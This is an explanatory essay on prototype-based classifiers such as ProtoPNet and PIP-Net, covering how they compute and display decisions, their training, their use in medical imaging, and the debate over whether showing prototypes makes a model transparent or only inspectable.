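# Prototype classifiers and transparency: what prototypes explain to domain experts, and what they leave unexplained

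## How a prototype classifier reaches and displays a decision

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies each new case by comparing it with a small set of stored examples, called prototypes. The usual comparison is with a doctor who reads an ultrasound scan of a breast lump, remembers an earlier scan with the same ragged outline where the biopsy found cancer, and leans towards cancer now. If a colleague asks why, the doctor can show the earlier scan, which serves as the prototype, beside the new one. A prototype classifier makes the same kind of comparison numerically. It measures how close the new scan is to each stored example, adds up the evidence for each class, and picks the class with the most.

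Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, which turn an image into a prediction through a long series of calculations that nobody can follow by eye. Researchers often explain such a network with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. A prototype classifier needs no second method, at least in principle, because it displays the comparisons that produced the prediction. People disagree about how much this achieves, and much of the disagreement is about details of the computation. Someone may look at every comparison and still not know what the model responds to, which matters a great deal to a clinician deciding whether to follow its advice.

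### From stored cases to stored parts

Prototype classifiers predate their neural versions. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) wanted to give domain specialists a short list of representative cases from a data set too large to read through. Their method draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate case, then searches for a small set of candidates whose balls cover as many training cases of their own class, and as few from other classes, as possible. A new case takes the class of its nearest prototype.

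When applied to 7,291 images of handwritten ZIP code digits, the method kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros as prototypes but only seven of the 1,005 ones, because people write a 1 in much the same way. The most accurate solution kept 3,372 prototypes, which is a long list for a specialist to read. After the first 458, each additional prototype covered no new training case except itself. The set that classifies best may therefore be quite different from one that a person can read.

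In this early method, the analyst chooses the distance measure. For digits, Bien and Tibshirani used one that other researchers had designed to disregard a digit's thickness and orientation. The measure's definition therefore gives at least part of the reason two digits count as similar.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a model, first presented in 2014, that groups cases into clusters. For each cluster, the model picks one real case as the prototype and lists the features that matter there. In a toy data set of cartoon faces, one prototype is a green, square face, and its list includes color and shape but not the eyes or mouth. People who saw clusters in this form did better at a task about them than people who saw the output of an older method. The model does not classify cases itself, so its users pass the cluster memberships to an ordinary classifier.

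Neural networks changed how prototype classifiers measure distance. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the second redraws the image from that list. Each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit became a list of 40 numbers. The classifier stored 15 prototypes as points in the space of all such lists, called the latent space. It measured an image's similarity to each prototype by the squared distance between them in that space, and based its prediction on weighted sums of these distances. The second network turned the prototypes into pictures.

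Li and colleagues described the resulting explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". That is fair, since the network uses the distances directly in its prediction. But one of the 15 prototypes looked like a 2, even though its weights tied it more strongly to 7 and 8, so a person who saw only the picture would have misjudged its role. Another problem was less obvious at the time. Training had shaped the latent space, so closeness in it had no explicit definition.

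### From image to prediction

The redrawing network failed to produce realistic prototypes when the training images were natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) introduced ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which does not use a redrawing network. ProtoPNet stores part-prototypes. Each one stands for a piece of a real training photograph, such as the head of a particular bird, and is displayed using that photograph. The network was tested mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

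A convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images, first converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 locations. It describes each location with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called its features. A part-prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can compare it with every location on the grid. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, the network compares 2,000 prototypes with 49 locations, a total of 98,000 comparisons per photograph.

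Each comparison yields a squared distance $d$: subtract one list from the other, number by number, square the differences and add them up. The network then converts $d$ into a similarity score,

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A perfect match ($d = 0$) receives the highest possible score, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. As $d$ grows, the score sinks towards zero and never becomes negative. The curve is steep close to a match and flat far from it. With $\varepsilon$ neglected, halving $d$ from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 0.65 to the score, while halving it from 4 to 2 adds only 0.18.

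Every prototype now has 49 scores, one for each location, and the network keeps only the largest. A feature that appears twice in the image therefore counts once, and the location of the best match does not affect the result. To get a total for each class, the network multiplies each prototype's remaining score by its weight for that class and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the totals into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each total and dividing each result by their sum.

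Medical prototype classifiers work in much the same way. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes one for breast ultrasound, with malignant and benign prototypes. The classifier uses the same score formula and starting weights as ProtoPNet, but it averages the scores of the few best locations, while ProtoPNet keeps only the best score.

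This example illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose a network has two malignant and two benign prototypes. In a new scan, the best-matching locations are at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from the malignant prototypes and 1 and 4 from the benign ones. Each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Added to malignant total | Added to benign total |
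|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant A | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Malignant B | 0.5 | 1.10 | +1.10 | −0.55 |
| Benign A | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| Benign B | 4 | 0.22 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Total | | | about 3.04 | about −0.83 |

Softmax converts these totals into a probability of malignancy of about 0.98. Anyone with a calculator can check this and see how much each comparison mattered. If malignant prototype A had matched nothing and scored zero, the probability would have been about 0.57, so nearly all of the model's confidence in this case comes from that one resemblance.

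### Training

ProtoPNet's training images are labeled only by species, not by parts such as the head or wing, so the training procedure has to determine which pieces of which photographs become prototypes. Chen and colleagues divided this procedure into three stages.

During the first stage the convolutional network and the prototypes change together while the class weights stay fixed, at +1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. The procedure minimizes a sum of three terms. One is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The others are the clustering loss and the separation loss, which for $n$ training images are

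$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\text{own-class } p_j}\;\min_{\text{locations } z}\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\text{other-class } p_j}\;\min_{\text{locations } z}\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

The clustering loss takes, for each image, the smallest squared distance between any of its locations and any prototype of its own class. Minimizing this distance brings at least one location in each image close to a prototype of the right class. The separation loss is the negative of the same smallest distance to prototypes of the wrong classes, so training increases that distance. Together with the negative weights, it discourages prototypes that fit several classes. For example, if a patch of blue sky lay close to a prototype of one gull species, images of every other species photographed against blue sky would increase the loss.

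At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest features found at any location in the training images of its class. The prototype then exactly matches the features of part of a real photograph, so a display can show that part.

But projection changes the model, so it could also change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that limits this effect. It assumes, among other things, that projection moves each prototype only a short way and that the weights for other classes are zero. The total of the correct class can then fall by at most $m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. The total of a wrong class can rise by at most the same amount, so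 a correct prediction survives if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice that bound. This condition is demanding. Because $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ always exceeds 2 in this range, a model with ten prototypes per class needs a lead of about 14 points or more. Projection may well leave predictions with a smaller lead unchanged too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The third stage adjusts only the class weights to improve accuracy, while a penalty pulls the weights between prototypes and other classes from −0.5 towards zero. The penalty is meant to remove reasoning by elimination, in which a bird is classified as one species because it doesn't resemble another. *This looks like what?*, a survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, but the original training procedure uses only the penalty. The weights are as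 much a part of the explanation as the pictures, because changing them changes the output even when the pictures and similarity scores stay the same. In the worked example, replacing the −0.5 weights with zero would give totals of 3.50 and 0.92 and lower the probability of malignancy from 0.98 to 0.93.

The three stages can repeat several times, and the model can then be pruned. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes usually showed background, and that an automatic step could remove them.

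### What the user sees

ProtoPNet displays its decision as a table with one row per prototype. Each row shows the training patch, the new image with a box or heat map over the region that matched best, the similarity score, the class weight, and the product of score and weight. The heat map is an enlarged version of the 7 by 7 grid of scores. The products add up to the class total at the bottom of the table.

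Chen and colleagues explain the sheet for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matched a prototypical woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. The sheet shows only these scores, from which a reader could conclude that the head matched about one and a half times as well as the wing. With $\varepsilon$ neglected, the scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.0015 for the head and 0.0125 for the wing, so the wing's squared distance is more than eight times the head's. Both comparisons are valid.

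The ultrasound system of Yan and colleagues gives radiologists a more compact display, with the overall probability of malignancy and six contribution scores, which combine similarity scores with class weights. The scores cover ordinary grayscale ultrasound, color Doppler (which shows blood flow) and elastography (which shows stiffness) images of the same lesion. All the prototypes come from lesions with a biopsy result. For grayscale and Doppler images, benign prototypes also had to come from lesions that radiologists had placed in the low-suspicion categories 3 and 4a of BI-RADS, the standard rating system for breast imaging, and malignant ones from categories 4c and 5. This rule excluded borderline lesions, so radiologists compare a new scan that may well be borderline with prototypes chosen to be clear-cut.

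A complete sheet for the bird classifier would list 2,000 prototypes, all of which take part in the computation, even if most contribute very little. In practice, users see only the few with the highest scores. The rows shown are accurate, but they don't add up to the total. Because users see so few prototypes, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, base their measures of prototype quality on the five highest-scoring prototypes per image.

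### Variants

Later designs mostly change how many prototypes there are, which classes may use them, or how they combine. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree in which each branching point tests for one part-prototype. ProtoPool learns which prototypes from a shared pool each class will use, so several species can share a prototype for a black wing, for example. Instead of storing prototype vectors, *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) trains the convolutional network so that each number in a location's list indicates the presence of one kind of part. It allows only zero or positive class weights.

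Because PIP-Net restricts its weights, every class total stays near zero when no known part is present. The model can then abstain, whereas ProtoPNet's softmax would still produce probabilities that sum to 1. PIP-Net illustrates each part with training patches that score highly for it, rather than with a single stored patch.

Medical researchers have adapted these designs. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes BRAIxProtoPNet++, which adds a second network that processes the whole image and trains the ProtoPNet part to learn from that network. It also takes each prototype from a different training image to keep the set varied.

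Prototype classifiers can also work with data other than images, although 42 of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues reviewed deal with images. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, apply the approach to patient records. Their network sorts each measurement into ranges, such as low, normal and high albumin, and groups a few measurements into a part, such as raised glucose together with a high body mass index. Its last training stage replaces each learned prototype with a part of a real patient's record, much as projection does with image patches. The user can read which measurements belong to a part and which ranges they fall in, whereas a patch of an ultrasound scan has no such description.

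### Faithfulness and the four claims

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. It is the main advantage that Chen and colleagues claim for ProtoPNet over post-hoc explanations. ProtoPNet computes its class totals from the image only through its similarity scores. If one instead searched an ordinary network for the image patches that most strongly activate some part of it, and called those patches prototypes, the explanation might be wrong because the patches would have played no part in the prediction.

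This argument is sound for the numbers, but a display also contains pictures, and people draw conclusions from them that the sums do not support. A user may read four distinct claims off the same display.

- **Which prototypes raised the score.** The arithmetic answers this outright. In the worked example malignant prototype A contributed 2.40 of the 3.04 points, and there is nothing to interpret, provided that the display includes the weights and does not leave out rows that matter.

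- **Where in the input the match lies.** The network does compute a best location, but on a 7 by 7 grid of features. The box that the user sees lies on the photograph. Schlinge and colleagues point out that the usual way of drawing it assumes that the convolutional network has kept spatial information in place, so that a corner of the grid still describes the same corner of the image. That is an assumption about the network, and it can fail while every number on the sheet is right.

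- **What property was matched.** A boxed patch of a lesion has an outline, a brightness, a texture and a size, and the squared distance lumps together differences in as many as 512 features, none of which has a name. Suppose the doctor from the beginning sees a ragged margin in both patches. The network may have matched the margin, or the grain of the image, or both. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) responds to this gap with a separate method that estimates how much different visual characteristics contributed to a match. The remedy is itself a post-hoc explanation, added to a model whose selling point was that it needed none. The older methods had less of a problem here, since Bien and Tibshirani could state what their distance ignored and the Bayesian case model listed the features that counted.

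- **Whether knowing any of this helps someone judge the decision.** This claim concerns people. A radiologist might see an apt comparison and rightly trust the model more, or see an equally apt comparison beside a wrong prediction and follow it into the error. The formula gives no way to tell which will happen more often, and finding out takes an experiment in which people judge cases with the prototypes in view and without them.

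## The case that prototypes make a classifier transparent by design

Researchers who build prototype classifiers usually claim that these models are transparent by design, and that adding an explanation to an ordinary neural network can't achieve the same thing. The best-known argument for this view comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's developers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposed that for decisions about parole or medical treatment, people should build models they can understand in the first place.

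### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin's main objection is that an imperfect imitation is wrong about some cases, and the user can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them. For example, an imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If the imitation were perfect, it could simply be used in place of the black box.

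Matching the original model's answers would not be enough either, because two models can reach the same answers from different information. Most models that predict whether a person will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data sets Rudin worked with, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant who relied on the imitation for an explanation would conclude that the original model used race when it did not. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it analyzed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

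Heat maps, which highlight the regions of an image that influenced a network, need not imitate the network, but they don't show how it used those regions. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map of evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Different post-hoc methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same model's decision on the same case, according to *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022). *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports a study of how clinicians in Australian critical care respond to such conflicts.

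ProtoPNet avoids at least part of the husky problem. Each species has its own prototypes, so the evidence for two species consists of different stored patches with different scores, even when the same region of the new photograph matches both. ProtoPNet also has no separate explanation model that could disagree with the classifier.

Rudin also argues that people who can see how a model calculates its score can tell what information it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. If they could see the calculation, they would know to consider seriousness separately. Similarly, a radiologist who sees that a score consists entirely of image comparisons knows that the patient's family history played no part in it.

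### What perfect fidelity covers

Barnett and colleagues, who built a prototype classifier for EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, state the claim in its strongest form. They write that inherently interpretable methods have "perfect fidelity", meaning that the explanation exactly matches the network's calculations. To see how much this covers, it helps to write out the whole calculation:

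$$x \;\longrightarrow\; f(x) \;\longrightarrow\; s_1,\dots,s_m \;\longrightarrow\; T_c=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{cj}\,s_j \;\longrightarrow\; \text{probabilities}.$$

Here $x$ is the new case, $f(x)$ the features the deep network computes from it, $s_j$ the similarity score for prototype $j$, $w_{cj}$ that prototype's weight for class $c$, and $T_c$ the total for class $c$.

The claim of perfect fidelity is true only from the similarities onwards, which is much less of the model than the phrase suggests. Anyone with all the similarities and weights can reproduce the model's output exactly, and a post-hoc imitation can't guarantee that. But the similarities don't explain the first step, which is nearly all of the deep network. In the EEG model, this step turns a recording into 1,275 numbers, and the explanation doesn't cover how it does so.

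The argument for transparency by design doesn't cover every display in a prototype system. Barnett and colleagues also show users a map on which each recording is a point and similar recordings lie near each other. They draw it by compressing each recording's 1,275 numbers into two coordinates. A flat map can't preserve all the distances between points in so many dimensions, so two recordings may look closer on the map than they are in the classifier's calculation. The map is therefore an approximation, much like the post-hoc explanations the researchers criticize.

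Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable. Its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what a particular model has learned, so someone has to look at the prototypes to check it.

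### Real cases that people can review

The remaining arguments are about what people can do with prototypes. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, recommend prototypes that correspond to real patients, because a clinician can then look at an actual medical record. They also note that clinicians often recall prototypical cases when they make judgments. Rudin started from a similar observation, that experts explain how they classify an image by pointing to parts of it and saying why those parts matter.

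Developers can decide which cases are good enough to serve as prototypes. Barnett and colleagues considered only 10,641 of their 50,697 EEG samples as candidates, each with at least 20 expert votes on its label. Pairs of raters agreed on only 52% of labels on average, so a comparison with a sample that one person had labeled would have been much weaker evidence.

Experts can also review all the prototypes before anyone uses the model, if the set is small. *PIPNet3D* (2024) describes a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. It starts training with 512 possible prototypes and ends with at most 11, which two radiologists could examine one by one. One prototype for healthy brains showed enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), which both radiologists considered a sign of Alzheimer's. A test of accuracy alone might not have revealed this. Reviewing the 2,000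 prototypes of a bird classifier would take far longer. Elhadri and colleagues also note that repeated training runs produce different prototypes, so experts have to repeat the review whenever developers train a new model.

### Removing a bad prototype

If reviewers find a bad prototype, the developers can delete it. Because each class total is a sum, they can also calculate how the deletion would have changed every past decision by leaving out that prototype's term.

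Deleting prototypes can leave a classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. *ProtoMIL* (2021) describes a classifier for microscope images of tissue. An automatic procedure removed about 30% of its prototypes, and after further training its accuracy was usually about the same. Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet's own pruning procedure on four data sets. Average accuracy fell on three of them, by about one percentage point for birds and for cars and by three points for recognizing attributes of animals. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. However, the pruned bird model appeared to rely on the background of the images about as much as before, so the procedure had probably missed many of the prototypes it was meant to remove.

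An automatic procedure can't determine which prototypes make medical sense. Elhadri and colleagues show a skin-lesion classifier with a prototype for colored patches, which appeared in the training images beside benign lesions but not malignant ones. Such a patch is a confounder, something that accompanies a class in the data without being part of it. The prototype may help classify the training images but fail in a clinic that doesn't use colored patches. A person can recognize the problem at once, but if the developers delete the prototype and continue training, the network may learn it again.

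ProtoPDebug, a method that Elhadri and colleagues describe, lets people correct a model whose prototypes depend on confounders. People inspect the model's explanations and flag these prototypes. Training then continues with an additional loss term that penalizes the model for learning them again. Reviewers only need to recognize bad prototypes, so they don't have to label every image or understand the network's features.

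That is harder when a prototype mixes several things, such as a lesion's edge and a patch beside it, because reviewers may not know which of them the model uses. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback may lower accuracy if useful features don't match human intuition, and that misleading or malicious feedback can corrupt the model. ProtoPDebug gives reviewers control over the model, but its results depend on how well they judge the pictures.

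IAIA-BL, a mammography model from Rudin's research group, involves experts earlier. Radiologists annotated the margins of breast masses, and the developers used these annotations to train the model. The annotations steer the model towards a property radiologists already describe and assess, whereas ProtoPNet's training images had only class labels.

### Accuracy against black-box models

Rudin calls the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, which matters for diagnosis because transparency would be harder to choose if it reduced accuracy. Her clearest evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns. In records from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

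Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. A finite data set often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this set of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes at least one model that people can follow. She presents this as a conjecture and acknowledges that such a model may be hard to find.

Images are a harder test because their raw data are pixels and deep networks have a large advantage over simpler methods. Rudin reported in 2018 that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. The EEG model of Barnett and colleagues was significantly more accurate than its black-box counterpart, but its feature extractor started from the black box's trained weights and was then trained further. The result shows that adding prototypes need not reduce accuracy, though some of the gain may come from the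 extra training.

Evaluations from 2025 are less favorable. Elhadri and colleagues list "non-competitive predictive performance" among the problems that discourage people from choosing part-prototype models. They add that these models often process inputs more slowly than black boxes and lose accuracy on noisy images. Schlinge and colleagues likewise regard matching black-box accuracy with a truly interpretable model as an unsolved problem. Their experiments compare prototype classifiers only with each other, using the same type of underlying network. The table gives average accuracy over four training runs, in percent.

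| Task | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet after pruning | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 70.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Car models | 82.6 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Animals, with different backgrounds in training and test images | 90.0 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Attributes of animals | 43.9 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four tasks, even though it is the only one of these designs that forbids negative weights. This supports Rudin's view that a constraint that makes a model easier to read need not make it less accurate. But the table doesn't include an ordinary network, so we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, a classifier loses by using prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues also expected their training setup to give lower accuracy than the original studies reported, so the figures don't represent each design's best accuracy.

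Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe the trade-off between accuracy and transparency as fundamental and say that transparent models often lack the capacity for complex images. Their examples of transparent models are linear models and decision trees, which don't contain a deep network. A prototype classifier does, so it keeps most of that capacity, but the network is also the part that is hardest to explain. Overall, the evidence suggests that prototype classifiers can match black boxes on some tasks, but it doesn't justify assuming that they will.

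### When the display omits part of the sum

An explanation is perfectly faithful only if it includes every prototype's contribution to the sum, and users rarely see them all. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Their model had 65 prototypes, far more than they could reasonably show a clinician. The four prototypes they displayed covered a mean of 42% of the model's reasoning, and users could not tell whether the rest agreed with what they saw.

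The researchers therefore removed all weights below 0.25 and trained the model further. Four prototypes then covered 80% on average. This large improvement came from changing the model to rely on fewer comparisons. The display must still cover less than 80% for some images. Adding a row with the combined contribution of all the hidden prototypes would make the numbers add up, although that row would have no picture to explain it.

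How long a complete explanation would be depends on the trained weights. In the bird experiments of Schlinge and colleagues, about 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest similarity score in an average photograph. For PIP-Net, the number was about 68. At first sight, a full explanation from ProtoPNet looks hopeless. But 99.3% of its class weights were practically zero after training, which leaves an average of about 14 prototypes that count for any one species. A list of 14 rows could show almost exactly how the model arrived at that species' total. (The probability also depends on the totals for the other 199 species.)

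The architecture alone doesn't ensure a short explanation, and the same design gave a very different result on animal attributes. Only 18% of the weights were close to zero, so the total for a single attribute, such as stripes, involved about 400 of the 490 prototypes. Almost half of the remaining weights were negative. No clinician would read a list like that, even though every number in it would be correct. Schlinge and colleagues had also started the weights between prototypes and other classes at zero, because the original value of −0.5 didn't give them the sparsity intended for ProtoPNet.

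### Explanations that depart from the model's own scoring

A more serious problem is that some prototype-based language models, which classify texts and display training texts as the explanation, can show the wrong prototypes. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined three of these models, ProtoTex, proto-lm and ProtoPatient, and found two faults.

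One fault is that ProtoTex and proto-lm select the prototypes closest to the new text and present them as the most influential, although a prototype's influence also depends on its weight. Suppose prototype A has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, while prototype B has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5. Prototype A contributes 0.18 to the total and B contributes 0.90, yet the explanation would put A first. ProtoPatient doesn't have this fault because it uses the similarities directly, without a layer of weights. Image classifiers can have the same fault, because any display that picks the rows with the highest similarity scores can omit a row that contributed more.

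The other fault is that the text shown for each prototype only approximates it. These models learn a prototype as a list of numbers, which people can't read, so they display the training text whose features are nearest to it. But the prediction uses the learned numbers, not the features of the displayed text. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between the two in ProtoTex and proto-lm and found that it was greater than zero for every prototype. ProtoPNet avoids this mismatch through projection.

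The proposed repair, Faithful Alignment, deals with both faults. It ranks prototypes by the product of similarity and weight for the predicted class and allows only positive weights, so a prediction can't depend on evidence against other classes. After training, it also projects every prototype onto its nearest training text, so the displayed text corresponds exactly to the numbers in the calculation.

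Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that the repair causes only minor losses of accuracy. That is fair for proto-lm and ProtoPatient, whose average accuracy rose by 0.72 and 0.64 percentage points, but ProtoTex lost 2.94 points on average and much more in some tests. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.0% with one underlying language model and from 77.6% to 63.1% with another. ProtoTex apparently lost accuracy because the repair removed calculations that it had relied on but that its explanations didn't show.

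The faults in these models are in their implementation, and their repair supports the advocates' case. Because the final calculation is simple, other researchers could find exactly where the explanation departed from it. But the models still need a language model to turn text into features, and Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how interpretable the whole system can be.

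## The case that a model can be inspected without being understood

A model is inspectable if people can display and examine its parts and intermediate results. Prototype classifiers do well by this definition, and critics seldom dispute that. They object that a person can examine everything displayed and still not understand the model. Whether they are right depends partly on what "understand" means.

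### What understanding would require

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the earth is warming but couldn't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez treats the ability to answer such what-if questions as a sign of understanding, and answering them takes some grasp of the larger system, in this case the atmosphere. He concludes that understanding a single decision of a machine-learning model requires some understanding of the model itself.

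The user of a prototype classifier can easily inspect the model without understanding it. A radiologist learns from the display that the malignancy score rose because part of the new scan resembled a stored malignant lesion. But the radiologist may still be unable to say what the score would have been if the lesion's margin had been smooth or the scan darker.

What people need to know about a model also depends on their job. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to estimate loan risk. A teller who enters an applicant's details only needs to know the model's inputs and outputs. The colleague who decides on the loan, or a regulator looking for discrimination, wants to know why the model rated the risk as high. Zednik thinks the answer has to name features of the world that this person can recognize, such as a low income or a foreign place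 of birth, because the model's internal variables would mean nothing to them.

Neither philosopher was writing about prototype classifiers. Páez limits his argument to models designed as black boxes, and Zednik sets aside models designed to avoid opacity. Still, a prototype classifier contains a deep network, so it seems fair to ask the same of it. A clinician who understands one should be able to say why the model counts two cases as similar, in terms such as outline or brightness. They should also be able to predict roughly what the model will do with a new case, and notice when it has made a mistake. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who has used a model for years may predict its output quite well without being able to explain it.

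### Transparent sums and opaque features

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. The table applies them to each half of a prototype classifier.

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | Weighted sum of similarities | Network that computes the features |
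|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time | Yes, if few prototypes count | No |
| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Mostly | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure well enough to know that it will work | Yes, once the rest of the model is fixed | No |

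Even a weight can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a simple model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A prototype's weight likewise depends on which other prototypes the model has, so it doesn't measure how strongly that one pattern indicates the disease.

Lipton, writing before ProtoPNet existed, classed "it looks like these other tumors" as a post-hoc explanation. He was thinking of a method that takes an ordinary trained network and looks up the training cases whose features are closest to those of the new one. ProtoPNet uses its comparisons to produce the prediction, but the doctor still sees much the same thing, a new tumor beside older ones that a network's features place close to it. Neither display includes a statement of what the tumors have in common.

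### The argument from opaque similarity

The critics' main argument runs as follows.

1. The class totals are weighted sums of similarity scores, and anyone can check them.
2. Each similarity score depends only on the distance between two lists of features.
3. A deep network computes those features, and nobody knows in general which visible properties they record.
4. A user who sees two matching patches therefore can't tell which shared property brought them close together.
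5. Without knowing this, the user can't reliably predict how the model will score a patch that shares some of those properties and lacks others, or tell a sound match from an accidental one.

The critics conclude that the display replaces one unexplained step with another. It shows that the network called this bird a red-bellied woodpecker because it treated the bird's head as similar to another head, but it doesn't show why the network treated the two heads as similar.

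Suppose a stored patch shows a woodpecker's head with a red crown, a long bill, fine feathers and some tree bark behind it. A new photograph matches it with a high score. The network may have responded to the color of the crown, the shape of the bill, the texture of the feathers or the bark. All four explanations fit the display equally well, but they predict different results if the photograph is changed. A black-and-white copy should score lower if the match came from color, but about the same if it came from the shape of the bill. Putting open sky behind the bird should lower the score if the match came from the bark. Researchers can run these experiments on the model, but a user looking at the display doesn't have the results.

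In a simplified example, the squared distance between an image patch and a prototype is the sum of four parts, one each for color, shape, texture and background. One patch differs from the prototype only in the shape of the bill, which adds 0.1. Another differs only in color, which also adds 0.1. Both patches get a similarity score of 2.40, so the score can't distinguish a difference in shape from a difference in color. Real networks are harder to interpret because their hundreds of features aren't sorted into categories like color and shape. Developers could print the difference on every feature, which would make the model more inspectable but wouldn't help the user understand it.

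Examples normally work because people know what they are examples of. Páez mentions the student who learns the rules of logic from the examples in a textbook and gradually learns to apply them elsewhere. The textbook also states the rules, so the student knows that only the form of an argument matters. A prototype comes without a rule, so users are likely to supply their own, probably the one an expert would use. Elhadri and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias when a rectangular patch covers several things at once. They show prototypes from a ProtoPNet that classifies neighborhoods by house price, in which each patch covers so much of the scene that nobody can tell which element the model relies on.

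The first four steps of the argument follow from how the model computes a score. The fifth is open to doubt, because people often predict things that they can't explain. A user who has seen a few hundred matches may learn to predict new ones, though only experiments with people can show whether this happens. Asking why one head resembles another, instead of why a whole photograph belongs to a species, can also be progress because the question is narrower, at least if the box on the photograph is in the right place.

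### Too many prototypes, different prototypes, prototypes without names

Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 45 propose new methods, so the designers of these models reported most of the problems in the survey themselves. The survey concludes that part-prototype models are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because they learn their prototypes without guidance about what the prototypes should mean.

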